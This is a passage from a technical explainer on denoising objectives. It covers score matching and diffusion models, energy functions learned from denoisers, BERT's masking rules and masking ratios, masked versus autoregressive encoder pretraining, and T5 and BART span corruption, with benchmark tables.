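Song and Ermon examined why sampling with a learned score works badly at a single, low noise level. Few training examples fall in low-density regions, so the network's scores there are unreliable, yet sampling usually starts in such a region. When they tested two well-separated Gaussian clusters in the plane, the estimated scores were accurate only near the clusters. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, the score of the clean data is also undefined. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the loss of a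 score-matching method fluctuated irregularly during training. It converged once Song and Ermon added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too little for a person to notice.

Even exact scores do not determine the proportions of clusters that don't overlap. If one of two such clusters holds a share π of the data, the density inside it is π p₁(x), where p₁ is the cluster's own density. The constant log π disappears from the gradient, just as the normalizing constant Z does. Song and Ermon gave one cluster a fifth of the data and the other four fifths, ran Langevin dynamics with the exact scores, and still got the wrong proportions.

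Under heavy noise, the score depends on the proportions of the data. Suppose that 80% of the data is at +1 and 20% is at −1. At x̃ = 1 and σ = 0.25, the best denoised value is 1.000 whether the shares are 80 and 20 or equal. At σ = 2, it is 0.74 with the unequal shares and 0.24 with equal ones, because the noisy clouds around the two points overlap and the score depends on each cloud's share of the data. But samples from data smoothed at σ = 2 don't resemble the original two points.

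Song and Ermon combined the advantages of heavy and light noise by training one network to estimate the scores at a decreasing series of noise levels, with the noise level as an extra input. To generate an image, they ran Langevin dynamics with the scores for the heaviest noise, used the result as the starting point for the next level down, and continued until the remaining noise was negligible. In a later analysis, they recommended spacing the levels so that neighbouring noisy distributions overlap enough for samples from one to be a useful start for the next. The 2019 model had an inception score, a measure of image quality and variety, of 8.87 on CIFAR-10, a record for models trained without class labels.

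Diffusion models also learn the score by denoising. They gradually add noise to an image until nothing of it remains, and they generate images by reversing this process. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* that the reverse process requires the score at each noise level, and that training minimises a weighted sum of denoising errors over all levels. Many diffusion models estimate the noise instead of the clean image, but each estimate can be computed from the other. With x̃ = x + σε, the best estimate of ε is −σ times the score. A diffusion model of this kind is thus a denoising autoencoder trained at many noise levels. Gradients are not defined over discrete tokens, so diffusion on text needs a different corruption and objective.

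### Does a denoiser contain an energy function?

Tweedie's formula guarantees that a perfect denoiser's correction, r(x̃) − x̃, is the gradient of σ² log q_σ. A trained network is never perfect, and its errors need not be the gradient of any function. For example, no function has gradient (−x₂, x₁) at every point (x₁, x₂) of the plane. These vectors circle the origin, so a function with this gradient would have to increase all the way around a circle and still return to its starting value.

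The function r can be a gradient only if its Jacobian is symmetric, meaning that ∂r_i/∂x_j = ∂r_j/∂x_i for every pair of coordinates. In an autoencoder with one hidden layer, tied weights ensure this symmetry and untied weights generally break it. Alain and Bengio nevertheless got much better results on the spiral with untied weights, and concluded that flexibility matters more than the existence of an exact energy. They also wrote that tied weights give a density with an infinite integral, but this is not true of Vincent's energy, in which the squared length of x outgrows all the other terms.

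Song and Ermon chose to have the network output the score instead of an energy. Training a network that outputs an energy E takes more computation, because the score is obtained by differentiating E and each training step must then differentiate the result again. The score is enough for generating images, but an energy has other uses, such as comparing the probabilities of two images or adding the energies of several models to impose several conditions at once.

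Energies computed from scores can also be unreliable. The difference in energy between two points is the integral of the negative score along a path between them, so the scores must be accurate along the whole path. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) illustrated this in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* with an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on zero but with different variances. In so many dimensions, nearly all samples from each Gaussian lie close to a sphere, and the space between the two spheres contains almost no samples. An energy network trained by score matching learned accurate scores on the data but wrong energies, even after correction by a constant.

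Their remedy, dual score matching, uses noise to connect the separate regions. The network outputs an energy U(y, t) for a noisy image y with d pixel values and noise variance t. Its gradient with respect to y should satisfy Tweedie's formula. Differentiating the logarithm of the smoothed density with respect to t gives a second condition:

∂U/∂t = E[ d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²) | y ].

Both right-hand sides are averages over clean images x, so the network can learn both by regression, with a weighted sum of the two errors as the training loss. Matching the derivative with respect to noise level keeps the energies consistent across noise levels. At the highest noise level, the data are almost exactly Gaussian and the normalising constant is known, so setting the energy at that level determines it at all the others. The network then outputs an estimate of the log-density in one evaluation.

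On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet photographs, the energy network denoised slightly better than an ordinary score network at seven of nine noise levels and slightly worse at the two lowest. Its negative log-likelihood was 3.36 bits per dimension, compared with 2.99 to 3.81 for the other recent models in the comparison, but Guth and colleagues warned that details of image processing and estimation can shift such figures by half a bit or more. Two networks trained on separate sets of images assigned nearly identical probabilities to the same image, which is good evidence that the energies reflect the distribution and not the particular training examples.

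The learned energies are also inconsistent with the idea that images lie on a single manifold of fixed, low dimension. Around some images, the density extended an appreciable distance in every direction, while around others it was concentrated in fewer dimensions, even at scales finer than the steps between brightness values. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends the method to noise whose strength varies with direction, which is needed to recover an image from partial or blurred measurements.

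Other recent methods learn a single energy landscape that does not depend on the noise level. *Energy Matching*, by Balcerak, Amiranashvili and colleagues (2025), first trains the negative gradient of a scalar function to carry samples in straight lines from noise to data. A second phase adds contrastive divergence, an older technique that lowers the energy of real images and raises that of generated ones. On CIFAR-10, the method reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 3.34, where lower is better. FID compares the classifier features of generated and real images. The best earlier model of its type in the comparison scored 8.61, and a larger diffusion model scored 2.45. Since the second phase is not denoising, the result does not show that denoising alone can learn a good energy.

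*Equilibrium Matching* (Wang and Du, 2025) trains a network by regression alone. The network receives a mixture γx + (1 − γ)ε of an image x and noise ε, but not γ itself, and learns to output (ε − x)c(γ). The factor c falls to zero at γ = 1, so the output should be zero at real images. To generate an image, the method starts from noise and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the output, as in gradient descent on an energy. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, this gave an FID of 1.90, against 2.06 for a comparable model that receives the noise level.

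In this case, even a perfect network's output may not be the gradient of an energy. Several values of γ could have produced the same input, and the best output averages over them with weights that depend on the input, which can make the matrix of derivatives asymmetric. Wang and Du therefore used random probes to measure the asymmetry of the trained network's derivatives. They found values below 0.0004, compared with zero for an exact gradient. This suggests that the output is close to a gradient, although the figure would be more informative if compared with the size of the derivatives.

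Forcing the output to be an exact gradient made the images worse. In a smaller model, the FID rose from 57.5 to between 73 and 76 when Wang and Du trained an explicit energy from scratch, and to 63.9 when they started from the trained ordinary model. They attributed this to second derivatives, which make training numerically unstable. Guth and colleagues found no loss of performance and credited their architecture, which computes the energy as half the inner product of the noisy image and a score network's output. Wang and Du tried a similar inner product without success. However, their network did not receive the noise level, and they measured image quality rather than denoising error, so the two experiments do not directly contradict each other. *Give Me a Brake!* (2026) proposes a variant of equilibrium matching intended to bridge implicit and explicit energies.

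### Do score learners make good encoders?

A network that can estimate the score of photographs at every noise level must have learned a great deal about them, but its representations may not be useful for recognising objects. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) investigated whether they are in *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* by changing a diffusion model step by step into a classical denoising autoencoder. After each change, they trained a linear probe on the first half of the network to sort ImageNet images into 1,000 classes.

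The original model, which received class labels during training, reached 57.5% accuracy. Chen and colleagues removed the labels and other elements intended for generation, and shifted training towards lighter noise. The learned features improved, raising accuracy to 63.4%, but the generated images got worse, with FID rising from 11.6 to 93.2.

The probe's accuracy depended mainly on the space in which the program added the noise. Like many diffusion models, the original compresses each image and adds noise to the compressed version. Adding noise directly to the pixels of full-size images gave an accuracy of only 23.6%. Compressing each 16-by-16-pixel patch separately with principal component analysis worked as well as using a trained neural network. The best results came from reducing each patch from 768 numbers to 16 or 32.

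Redundancy probably explains much of this. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so averaging them reduces independent noise. In a uniform region, the mean of 256 noisy pixels has a sixteenth of the noise of a single pixel. A network can therefore remove much of the damage by local smoothing, without recognising anything. Noise on the principal components alters the coarse pattern of a whole patch, so local averaging does not remove it. Chen and colleagues compared the effect with masking whole patches.

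Training at one noise level instead of several reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 61.5%, so most of the useful features came from denoising itself rather than the diffusion process. The final model receives an image with noise on its principal components and outputs the clean image. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images classified correctly by this model, by a masked autoencoder, which predicts hidden patches, and by MoCo v3, a contrastive method that trains a network to represent two altered versions of the same image similarly.

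| Method | Linear probe, 86 million weights | Linear probe, 304 million weights | Fine-tuning, 86 million weights | Fine-tuning, 304 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | 66.6 | 75.0 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| Masked autoencoder | 68.0 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 83.2 | 84.1 |

Gaussian denoising thus came close to matching masking, but only after Chen and colleagues chose the noise to suit recognition. MoCo v3 had a large lead with linear probes on the smaller network, but the lead disappeared with fine-tuning, which can also use information that a linear probe misses.

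Later tests suggest that the noise level also matters when extracting the representation. Li and colleagues fed images with different amounts of noise to pretrained diffusion models and trained linear classifiers on the models' internal features. Accuracy peaked at intermediate noise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The features depended heavily on fine detail when there was little noise, while too much noise obscured the content.

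They also measured how stable the features remained throughout training when the same image was cropped, altered or given fresh noise. With plenty of data, stability and image quality improved together. Chen and colleagues compared different designs, whereas Li and colleagues compared stages in the training of one design, so the two findings do not conflict. With only 4,096 training images, stability improved at first and then declined, and soon afterwards the model began to reproduce its training images. A network that memorises can still reduce its denoising loss on the training set, because the best denoiser for a finite set of images pulls every noisy input towards those images.

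## BERT and masked language modelling

Text consists of discrete tokens, so Gaussian noise does not suit it. The most common corruption hides whole tokens instead. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) made this a standard way to pretrain language encoders. The idea came from the cloze test, a 1953 method of measuring how readable a text is by having people fill in missing words.

BERT stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. Devlin and colleagues at Google trained two versions, one with 110 million weights and one with 340 million. Both went through the training text about 40 times. It contained 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from the English Wikipedia.

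### The 80/10/10 rule

For each passage, the program selects 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a special mask token and 10% with random tokens from the vocabulary of 30,000, and it leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The loss is the cross-entropy at the selected positions only:

L = −Σ_{i in M} log p(x_i | x̃),

where M is the set of selected positions, x_i is the original token at position i, and x̃ is the damaged passage. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the program selects 150. On average, 120 of them become mask tokens, 15 become random tokens and 15 stay as they are. The other 850 tokens serve as context and add nothing to the loss.

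Replacing all 150 with the mask token would be simpler, but the mask token never appears after pretraining. If the network had to make predictions only at mask tokens, it could learn to compute good representations there and nowhere else. Under the 80/10/10 rule, the network might also have to make a prediction at any unmasked position, and the token there might be wrong.

If a selected position contains an ordinary token, either the program left the original in place or it drew this token at random from 30,000 candidates. The two cases are equally common, so if the surrounding text gives the token a small probability p, the odds that it is the original are about 30,000p to 1. The best possible network would base its prediction on these odds. Suppose the sentence is "my dog is hairy", an example from Devlin and colleagues. If the context gives "hairy" a probability of 1%, the odds are about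 300 to 1, and the network should predict the token already there. If the program has put "apple" there instead, and the context gives "apple" a probability of one in a million, the odds are 0.03 to 1, and the network should rely on the context. Without random replacements, the network could copy every ordinary token, while without unchanged tokens it would learn that an ordinary token at a selected position is almost always wrong.

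In the original experiments, the mixture made little difference after fine-tuning. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy was 84.2% with the 80/10/10 rule and 84.3% with mask tokens alone. The mixture helped more in finding the names of people, places and organisations, especially when Devlin and colleagues froze BERT and trained a new network on its representations. In that test, the mixture scored 94.9 and mask tokens alone scored 94.0. This fits the original concern, since frozen weights cannot adapt to text without mask tokens.

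In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with a larger share of selected tokens. Using only mask tokens was slightly better on four of five fine-tuned tasks, and they recommended dropping the mixture.

### The gain from context on both sides

Devlin and colleagues also trained the smaller model from left to right on the same data. To isolate the effect of this change, they trained both versions without BERT's second pretraining task, which was to predict whether one passage really followed another. Later encoders, including ModernBERT (2024), dropped that task because it added computation without improving results.

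The masked model scored 83.9% on MNLI, compared with 82.1% for the left-to-right model. The gap was much larger on SQuAD, a test in which the model marks the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, where the masked model scored 87.9 and the left-to-right model 77.8. Finding where an answer begins and ends is hard without the words that follow. Adding a bidirectional layer to the left-to-right model during fine-tuning raised its SQuAD score to 84.9, still three points below the masked model.

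This test changed both the pretraining objective and the context available during fine-tuning. The left-to-right model was fine-tuned without later context because lifting that restriction made its results worse. The experiment therefore does not show how good an encoder could be if it were trained autoregressively first and allowed to attend to both sides afterwards.

### How many tokens to hide

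BERT predicts only 15% of its input tokens, so a batch of 128,000 tokens gives it 19,200 predictions to learn from. Devlin and colleagues found that masked training converged slightly more slowly than left-to-right training but overtook it in MNLI accuracy almost immediately. They chose 15% as a compromise, and researchers used the same rate for most later models without testing alternatives.

Hiding more tokens gives the network more predictions to make per passage but less context for each. Wettig and colleagues varied these opposing effects separately. To predict fewer tokens than they hid, they ignored some of the hidden positions in the loss. To predict more, they made several copies of each passage and hid different tokens in each. The table shows accuracy on MNLI after fine-tuning.

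| Tokens hidden in each copy | Tokens predicted per passage | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 83.7 |
| 40% | 40% | 84.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 84.1 |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7 |
| 10% | 40% | 86.3 |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9 |

Results improved when the model predicted more tokens and worsened when more of the context was hidden. The best setting requires more compute, since predicting 40% of the tokens while hiding 5% at a time takes eight passes over each passage. In ordinary training, where the model predicts every token that is hidden, a 40% rate did better than 20% because the benefit of extra predictions outweighed the loss of context.

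Wettig and colleagues found that the best ratio for ordinary masking rose with model size, from about 15% for 51 million weights to 20% for 124 million and 40% for 354 million. For the largest model, masking 40% instead of 15% raised the SQuAD score from 88.0 to 89.8 and the MNLI accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%. On two other tasks, the 40% model matched the 15% model's final score in about half the training time. However, they used a short training recipe and lacked the resources to repeat their pretraining runs. When they trained for more than four times as many steps, the two ratios gave similar results.

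As with neighbouring pixels, a higher masking ratio also removes local clues, such as a visible "Kong" next to a hidden "Hong". Independent masking hides both words 2.25% of the time at a ratio of 15%, and 16% of the time at 40%. This may explain why methods that deliberately mask whole phrases had no clear advantage once Wettig and colleagues used the best ratio for each method.

A model can be very bad at restoring text and still learn representations that help with other tasks. When 80% of the tokens were hidden during pretraining, the network's predictions for a hidden token were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 1,141 equally likely tokens, compared with 18 at the usual masking ratio. After fine-tuning, it still scored 80.8% on MNLI, while a network without pretraining scored 61.5%.

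Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, adopted a masking ratio of 30% for ModernBERT, citing the finding that 15% was too low. ModernBERT has versions with 149 million and 395 million weights, accepts up to 8,192 tokens at once (BERT accepts 512) and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text and code. The smaller version scored 88.4 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI, compared with 84.7 for the smaller BERT. Since the architecture and the data also changed, this gain is weak evidence about the effect of the masking ratio.

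Later comparisons found that the best masking ratio depends on the task. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, tested 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% at three model sizes. For retrieval (finding the documents relevant to a query), 50% was best at every size. For question answering, 20% was best with 210 million and 610 million weights, and 40% with 1 billion. Several of their curves dip at 30%, but this may be due to chance, because they trained only one model for each combination of size and ratio. *Avey-B* (2026) also reports that its smaller model did best at 20% to 30% on most tasks and at 50% on retrieval.

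Park, Lee and Kang (2026) argued in *UltraBERT* that earlier studies had confused final model quality with learning speed. In their runs at a masking ratio of 30%, scores on downstream tasks stopped improving after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, although the pretraining loss kept falling. The studies that favoured high ratios had used 10 to 100 billion tokens. Park and colleagues therefore trained each model past the point where its scores levelled off, using 1 trillion tokens for ratios of 30% and 50%, 2 trillion for 15%, and 5 trillion for the lowest ratios.

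For a model with 150 million weights, the GLUE score fell steadily as the masking ratio rose, from 89.5 at 6% to 87.5 at 50%. The score on BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests, rose from 43.5 to 45.0. Models with 380 million and 1.3 billion weights showed the same pattern, so larger models did not need higher ratios. The 6% model had processed five times as much text as the 50% model but had made fewer predictions, about 300 billion compared with 500 billion.

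For classification, this agrees with Wettig and colleagues' table. Once a model has had enough training, extra predictions stop helping, but the damage to the context remains. That doesn't explain why retrieval benefits from a high masking ratio. Park and colleagues noticed that models trained at high ratios spread their representations over more dimensions, which might make it easier to tell documents apart. When they added a penalty that forced a model trained with 6% masking to spread its representations similarly, its GLUE score fell. Retrieval improved, but by less than with 50% masking, so the spread explains at most part of the benefit.

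They solved this by using both ratios in the same batch, with four passages masked at 5% for each one masked at 50%. The two groups share the encoder but have separate output layers. This gave 89.4 on GLUE and 45.1 on BEIR, about as good as the best single ratio for each benchmark. With a shared output layer, the scores were 88.9 and 44.7. Drawing the ratio at random between 5% and 50% was no better than using 30% throughout.

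### Masked against autoregressive training

By 2025, some of the best text encoders were large autoregressive models that researchers had adapted after pretraining. These models were bigger than typical encoders and were trained on more text, so it was unclear whether the autoregressive objective contributed to their performance. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues kept everything else equal to isolate its effect. They trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion weights. The standard run used 100 billion tokens of English web text, in the same order for every model.

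They then fine-tuned the models on 12 datasets, trying six learning rates and five random seeds in each case, for a total of 15,120 runs. During fine-tuning, every model could attend to both sides, including those pretrained to attend only to the left. This removes the handicap of the left-to-right model in the BERT experiment. The table shows the results for models with 610 million weights and a masking ratio of 40%. Each figure is an average over three datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

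| Task | Masked only | Autoregressive only | 25% autoregressive, then 75% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying whole texts | 87.0 | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| Labelling names in a text | 92.2 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| Question answering | 62.8 | 42.1 | 67.8 |
| Retrieval | 79.6 | 76.2 | 79.9 |

Masked training clearly outperformed autoregressive training on question answering and on classifying whole texts. The gap in classification grew with model size, from 2.1 points at 210 million weights to 5.6 at 1 billion. In question answering, much of the difference came from ReCoRD, a dataset that requires common-sense reasoning, where the autoregressive model scored 0.4 and the masked model 39.9. The gap on SQuAD was 8.3 points. In retrieval, masked training also led at every size, but by only 1.3 points at 1 billion weights.

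Autoregressive training compared best with masked training at labelling names, matching it at 210 million weights and beating it by half a point at 610 million. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggested that recognising a name depends less on the wider context. But the advantage at 610 million disappears if the masked model uses a masking ratio of 20%, which gave 92.8. Speed is a stronger argument for autoregressive training. After 5,000 of 42,000 steps, or about 12 billion tokens, the autoregressive model was ahead on all four types of task, scoring 65.2 against 54.5 in retrieval. Its later gains were smaller, and masked training overtook it on everything except names. Autoregressive models were also less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning.

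These results suggested combining the two objectives. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues split a fixed number of steps between an autoregressive phase and a masked phase, testing several splits at three training lengths. Spending the first quarter of the steps on autoregressive training beat masked training alone in 11 of the 12 comparisons of task averages. The exception was a retrieval comparison, which it lost by 0.25 points, well within the margin of error. The combined model in the table also beats the best purely masked model of its size across the four masking ratios, though by only about 0.3 points outside question answering. Longer autoregressive phases were less reliable. An even split lowered the question-answering score to 59.5, though this figure is uncertain because scores on ReCoRD varied widely between fine-tuning runs.

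The first phase probably helps because it makes more predictions from the same text. With 100 billion tokens and a masking ratio of 40%, masked training alone makes 40 billion predictions, while the combined schedule makes 55 billion. The number of predictions can't fully explain the gain, because purely autoregressive training makes nearly 100 billion and gives the worst results on three of the four types of task. The model also needs enough masked training to learn to use context on both sides.

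Autoregressive training followed by masked training also helped when starting from finished models. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues took a masked model and an autoregressive model, each trained on the full 100 billion tokens, and gave both another 22,000 steps of masked training. The model that began as autoregressive finished ahead in classification (88.4 against 87.5) and in labelling names, about level in retrieval, and one point behind in question answering. After 2,000 steps it had been 16 points behind in question answering, so the conversion takes substantial training.

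*Seq vs Seq* (2025) found less benefit from conversion in Ettin, a family of matched encoders and autoregressive models with 17 million to 1 billion weights. On the two measures where the original encoders beat the autoregressive models, the largest converted model scored 43.2 and 89.0, and the original encoder scored 43.4 and 91.8. The two studies may disagree because they used different proportions of pretraining to conversion. According to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026), the Ettin models were trained on 1.7 trillion tokens before a conversion with 50 billion. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used about as many tokens for conversion, but only 100 billion for the pretraining before it.

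It is also unclear whether the combined schedule would keep its advantage in much longer training. The controlled study used 100 billion training tokens, far fewer than the 1 to 2 trillion at which Park and colleagues saw scores level off, and an early advantage matters less when both models train until they stop improving. The study covered only English, one architecture and models of up to 1 billion weights.

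### An autoregressive detour

Touchent and de la Clergerie tested a related idea on encoders that had already completed masked pretraining. Engineers often adapt such encoders to a specialised field by continuing masked training on texts from that field. Touchent and de la Clergerie instead switched to autoregressive training for this stage, then returned to masked training for a tenth as many tokens. They compared the result with a model trained on the same biomedical texts for the same number of tokens, but with masked training throughout.

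In French, the detour raised the average score on eight tasks by 2.8 points, to 61.6, for a model with 150 million weights, and by 1.2 points for one with 350 million. The smaller model improved on all eight tasks. In English, the average gain over 11 tasks was between 0.3 and 0.8 points, and the detour improved scores on seven of them. Touchent and de la Clergerie attributed the difference to the starting models. The English one, ModernBERT, had already been trained on scientific literature, while the French one had been trained on general web text and had more room to improve.

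Their explanation is that predicting every token makes lasting changes to the lower layers of the network. They compared how the two kinds of model represented the same texts. In the lowest eight of 22 layers, the difference was 5 to 44 times as large as between two masked models trained with different random seeds. In the middle and upper layers, it was about as large as the difference between seeds. The difference persisted even when the final masked phase was as long as the detour.

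To test whether these changes caused the improvement, Touchent and de la Clergerie froze groups of layers in the smaller French model. Freezing the lowest eight during the detour lowered the score from 61.6 to 59.3, close to the 58.9 of the purely masked model. Freezing the next seven instead gave 61.2. Freezing the lowest eight only during the return to masked training also gave 61.2, so most of their useful changes had already happened during the detour.

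This is good evidence that the benefit requires changes in the lower layers, but weaker evidence that the number of predictions is responsible, because the detour also changed the direction of reading. Testing a masked model that makes as many predictions per passage, as in Wettig and colleagues' experiment with repeated copies, would separate the two effects. The freezing experiments also lack a masked run with the same layers frozen, which might have lost accuracy as well. When Touchent and de la Clergerie copied the lower layers into the masked model, it became slightly worse, presumably because its upper layers had adapted to different inputs.

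### Where encoders are in use

Chatbots and other text generators are autoregressive, but much of the work around them is sorting and searching text, which smaller encoders can do with less computation. In a typical search system, an encoder turns each document into a vector once and stores it. The system then encodes each incoming query and looks for the nearest stored vectors. Many chatbots use such a search to find material for their answers. Warner and colleagues noted in late 2024 that encoders for retrieval made up more than half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They also list detecting toxic prompts and directing queries to suitable tools as uses for encoders. Park and colleagues add filtering the training data of large language models and scoring those models' answers during reinforcement learning.

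Encoders are still improving. In Park and colleagues' comparison of models with at most 500 million weights, the larger BERT scores 85.2 on GLUE and 38.6 on BEIR, while the larger ModernBERT scores 90.4 and 45.2. Of the other models, an Ettin encoder did best on GLUE (90.8) and LFM2.5-Encoder, which Liquid AI released in 2026, did best on BEIR (47.3). UltraBERT, from October 2026, beats both, with 91.0 and 47.7. The comparison leaves out DeBERTaV3, a 2021 encoder that learned to detect replaced tokens. In Warner and colleagues' tests, its larger version scored 91.4 on GLUE but only 25.6 on BEIR. UltraBERT's largest gains are in retrieving code and mathematics. Besides the two masking ratios, its training uses a larger model as a teacher. UltraBERT learns to match the teacher's probabilities only on the lightly masked passages, because doing so at a ratio of 50% made retrieval worse.

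Developers have also begun to use the combined schedule. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish encoder with 149 million weights, trained from scratch, first autoregressively and then with masked prediction. Turkish builds long words from many suffixes, so the developers considered masking whole words instead of single tokens. They calculated that 59% of the words in running text consist of a single token, for which the two methods are identical, and kept the simpler single-token masking without testing the other method.

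Some developers skip masked training. In *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) took Gemma 2, an autoregressive model from Google, and let it attend to both sides only during fine-tuning. The 2-billion-weight model averaged 89.4 on GLUE, compared with 88.6 for the best version that attended only to the left. On a test of ranking search results, it outperformed a 1.5-billion-weight model trained to fill in missing text. Such models can benefit from the very large investment in text generators, but this one is about five times the size of the larger ModernBERT, which matters when processing millions of documents.

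## T5, BART and UL2: rewriting damaged text

BERT can put only one token in each blank and predicts every blank separately, so it cannot restore a phrase of unknown length and has no natural way to write a summary or a translation. An encoder-decoder model can do all of these. Its encoder reads the damaged text, with each token attending to the text on both sides of it. Its decoder writes the missing text from left to right, attending at each step to the encoder's output and the tokens already written. The decoder stops when it produces an end marker, so the output can have any length.

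If y_1, …, y_m are the tokens of the output, the model gives the whole output the probability

p(y | x̃) = p(y_1 | x̃) × p(y_2 | y_1, x̃) × … × p(y_m | y_1, …, y_{m−1}, x̃).

In the earlier example, "She flew to ___ ___" ends in "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. After "New", an ideal decoder gives "York" a probability of 1, so it never produces "New Angeles". Predicting the blanks separately gives an expected loss of at least ln 2 (0.693 nats) per blank, or 1.386 nats in total. The ideal decoder's expected loss is half that, because the second word adds none.

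### Span corruption in T5

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, treated every language task as turning one text into another. Their model, T5, even classifies by writing the name of the class. Pretraining has the same format. Take their example, "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." The program selects "for", "inviting" and "last", and replaces each unbroken run of selected words with a marker token. With the markers written as {A}, {B} and {C}, the encoder receives

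Thank you {A} me to your party {B} week.

and the decoder learns to write

{A} for inviting {B} last {C}

The loss is the cross-entropy over this target, including the markers. The input does not show that two words are missing at {A} and one at {B}, so the decoder must predict where each run ends. It ends a run by writing the next marker.

Raffel and colleagues first selected tokens independently, but later selected spans averaging three tokens, which makes the sequences shorter. In a text of 512 tokens with 15% hidden, the program removes about 77 tokens in about 26 spans. The encoder receives 512 − 77 + 26 = 461 tokens, and the target has 77 + 26 + 1 = 104. Selecting 77 tokens independently would produce about 65 runs, giving 500 input tokens and 143 target tokens.

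To compare objectives, Raffel and colleagues pretrained models with 220 million weights on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned them. They repeated only the standard setting, which hides 15% of tokens, each chosen independently. Over ten runs, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 points on GLUE, 0.34 on SQuAD (scored by the percentage of answers that match exactly) and 0.42 on SuperGLUE, a harder collection of language tasks.

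| Pretraining task | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 50.3 | 53.0 |
| Restore the order of shuffled tokens | 73.2 | 67.6 | 58.5 |
| Continue a text from its first part | 80.7 | 78.0 | 65.3 |
| Write out the whole text after BERT-style corruption | 83.0 | 80.7 | 69.9 |
| Write only the missing tokens, deleted without markers | 84.4 | 80.5 | 68.7 |
| Write only the missing tokens, with markers, 10% hidden | 82.8 | 80.4 | 69.6 |
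| The same, 15% hidden (standard setting) | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| The same, 25% hidden | 83.0 | 81.0 | 70.5 |
| The same, 50% hidden | 81.3 | 79.8 | 70.3 |
| 15% hidden, in spans of mean length 3 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 72.5 |
| 15% hidden, in spans of mean length 10 | 82.9 | 81.8 | 70.4 |

Filling in missing text clearly outperformed continuing a text (prefix language modelling) and reordering shuffled tokens. Its variants differed much less from one another. Deletion scored high on GLUE largely because of one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, which resembles noticing that a word is missing. Raffel and colleagues concluded that developers should choose among such objectives mainly by how much computation they require.

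The architecture made a larger difference. With the same denoising task, a single network that attended to both sides of the input scored 81.8 on GLUE, and one that attended only to the left scored 74.7. The encoder-decoder has twice as many weights as these networks but needs about the same computation, because each token passes through only half of it. The extra weights explain little of its lead, since a version that shared weights between the encoder and decoder still scored 82.8.

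### Five ways to damage a document

In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) had the decoder write out the whole original document. Because the input and output don't have to line up, the input can be corrupted in any way. They tested five kinds of corruption, which the table illustrates with "The ferry was late. We missed the concert." SQuAD scores use the more lenient scale from the BERT section, which gives credit for partly correct answers. XSum tests summarisation of news articles, and ELI5 tests long answers to open questions. Scores for both are given as perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions; lower is better.

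| Corruption | Damaged copy | SQuAD | XSum | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The ___ was late. We missed the ___. | 90.4 | 7.08 | 25.05 |
| Deletion | The was late. We missed the. | 90.4 | 6.90 | 24.61 |
| Infilling | The ___ late. We missed ___ the concert. | 90.8 | 6.61 | 24.26 |
| Sentence shuffling | We missed the concert. The ferry was late. | 85.4 | 10.93 | 41.87 |
| Rotation | missed the concert. The ferry was late. We | 77.2 | 17.14 | 53.69 |

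In infilling, a single blank replaces a span of random length, averaging three tokens. About 5% of the spans have length zero, so the program inserts a blank where nothing is missing, as before "the concert" in the table. The model must predict how much text belongs in each blank.

Shuffling and rotation did badly on their own, probably because they leave every word in the input, so the decoder can copy the words once it has found the right order. Deletion helped more than masking on writing tasks, and infilling was the best of the five on all three tests in the table. An ordinary left-to-right model did better than infilling on ELI5, with a perplexity of 21.40, but scored only 76.7 on SQuAD. Lewis and colleagues suggested that BART is less effective when the input only loosely constrains the output.

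Adding sentence shuffling to infilling clearly helped on only one test, another collection of news summaries, where perplexity fell from 5.83 to 5.41. Lewis and colleagues still used both for their large model, with 30% of tokens hidden, because they expected larger models to learn more from shuffling. This model scored 94.6 on SQuAD, the same as RoBERTa, an improved BERT trained with the same resources. On XSum, it scored 22.3 on ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap in word pairs with a human summary, while the previous best system, built on BERT, scored 16.5. BART had thus learned to generate text without becoming much worse at classification or at finding answers.

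### Mixing short gaps, long gaps and continuations

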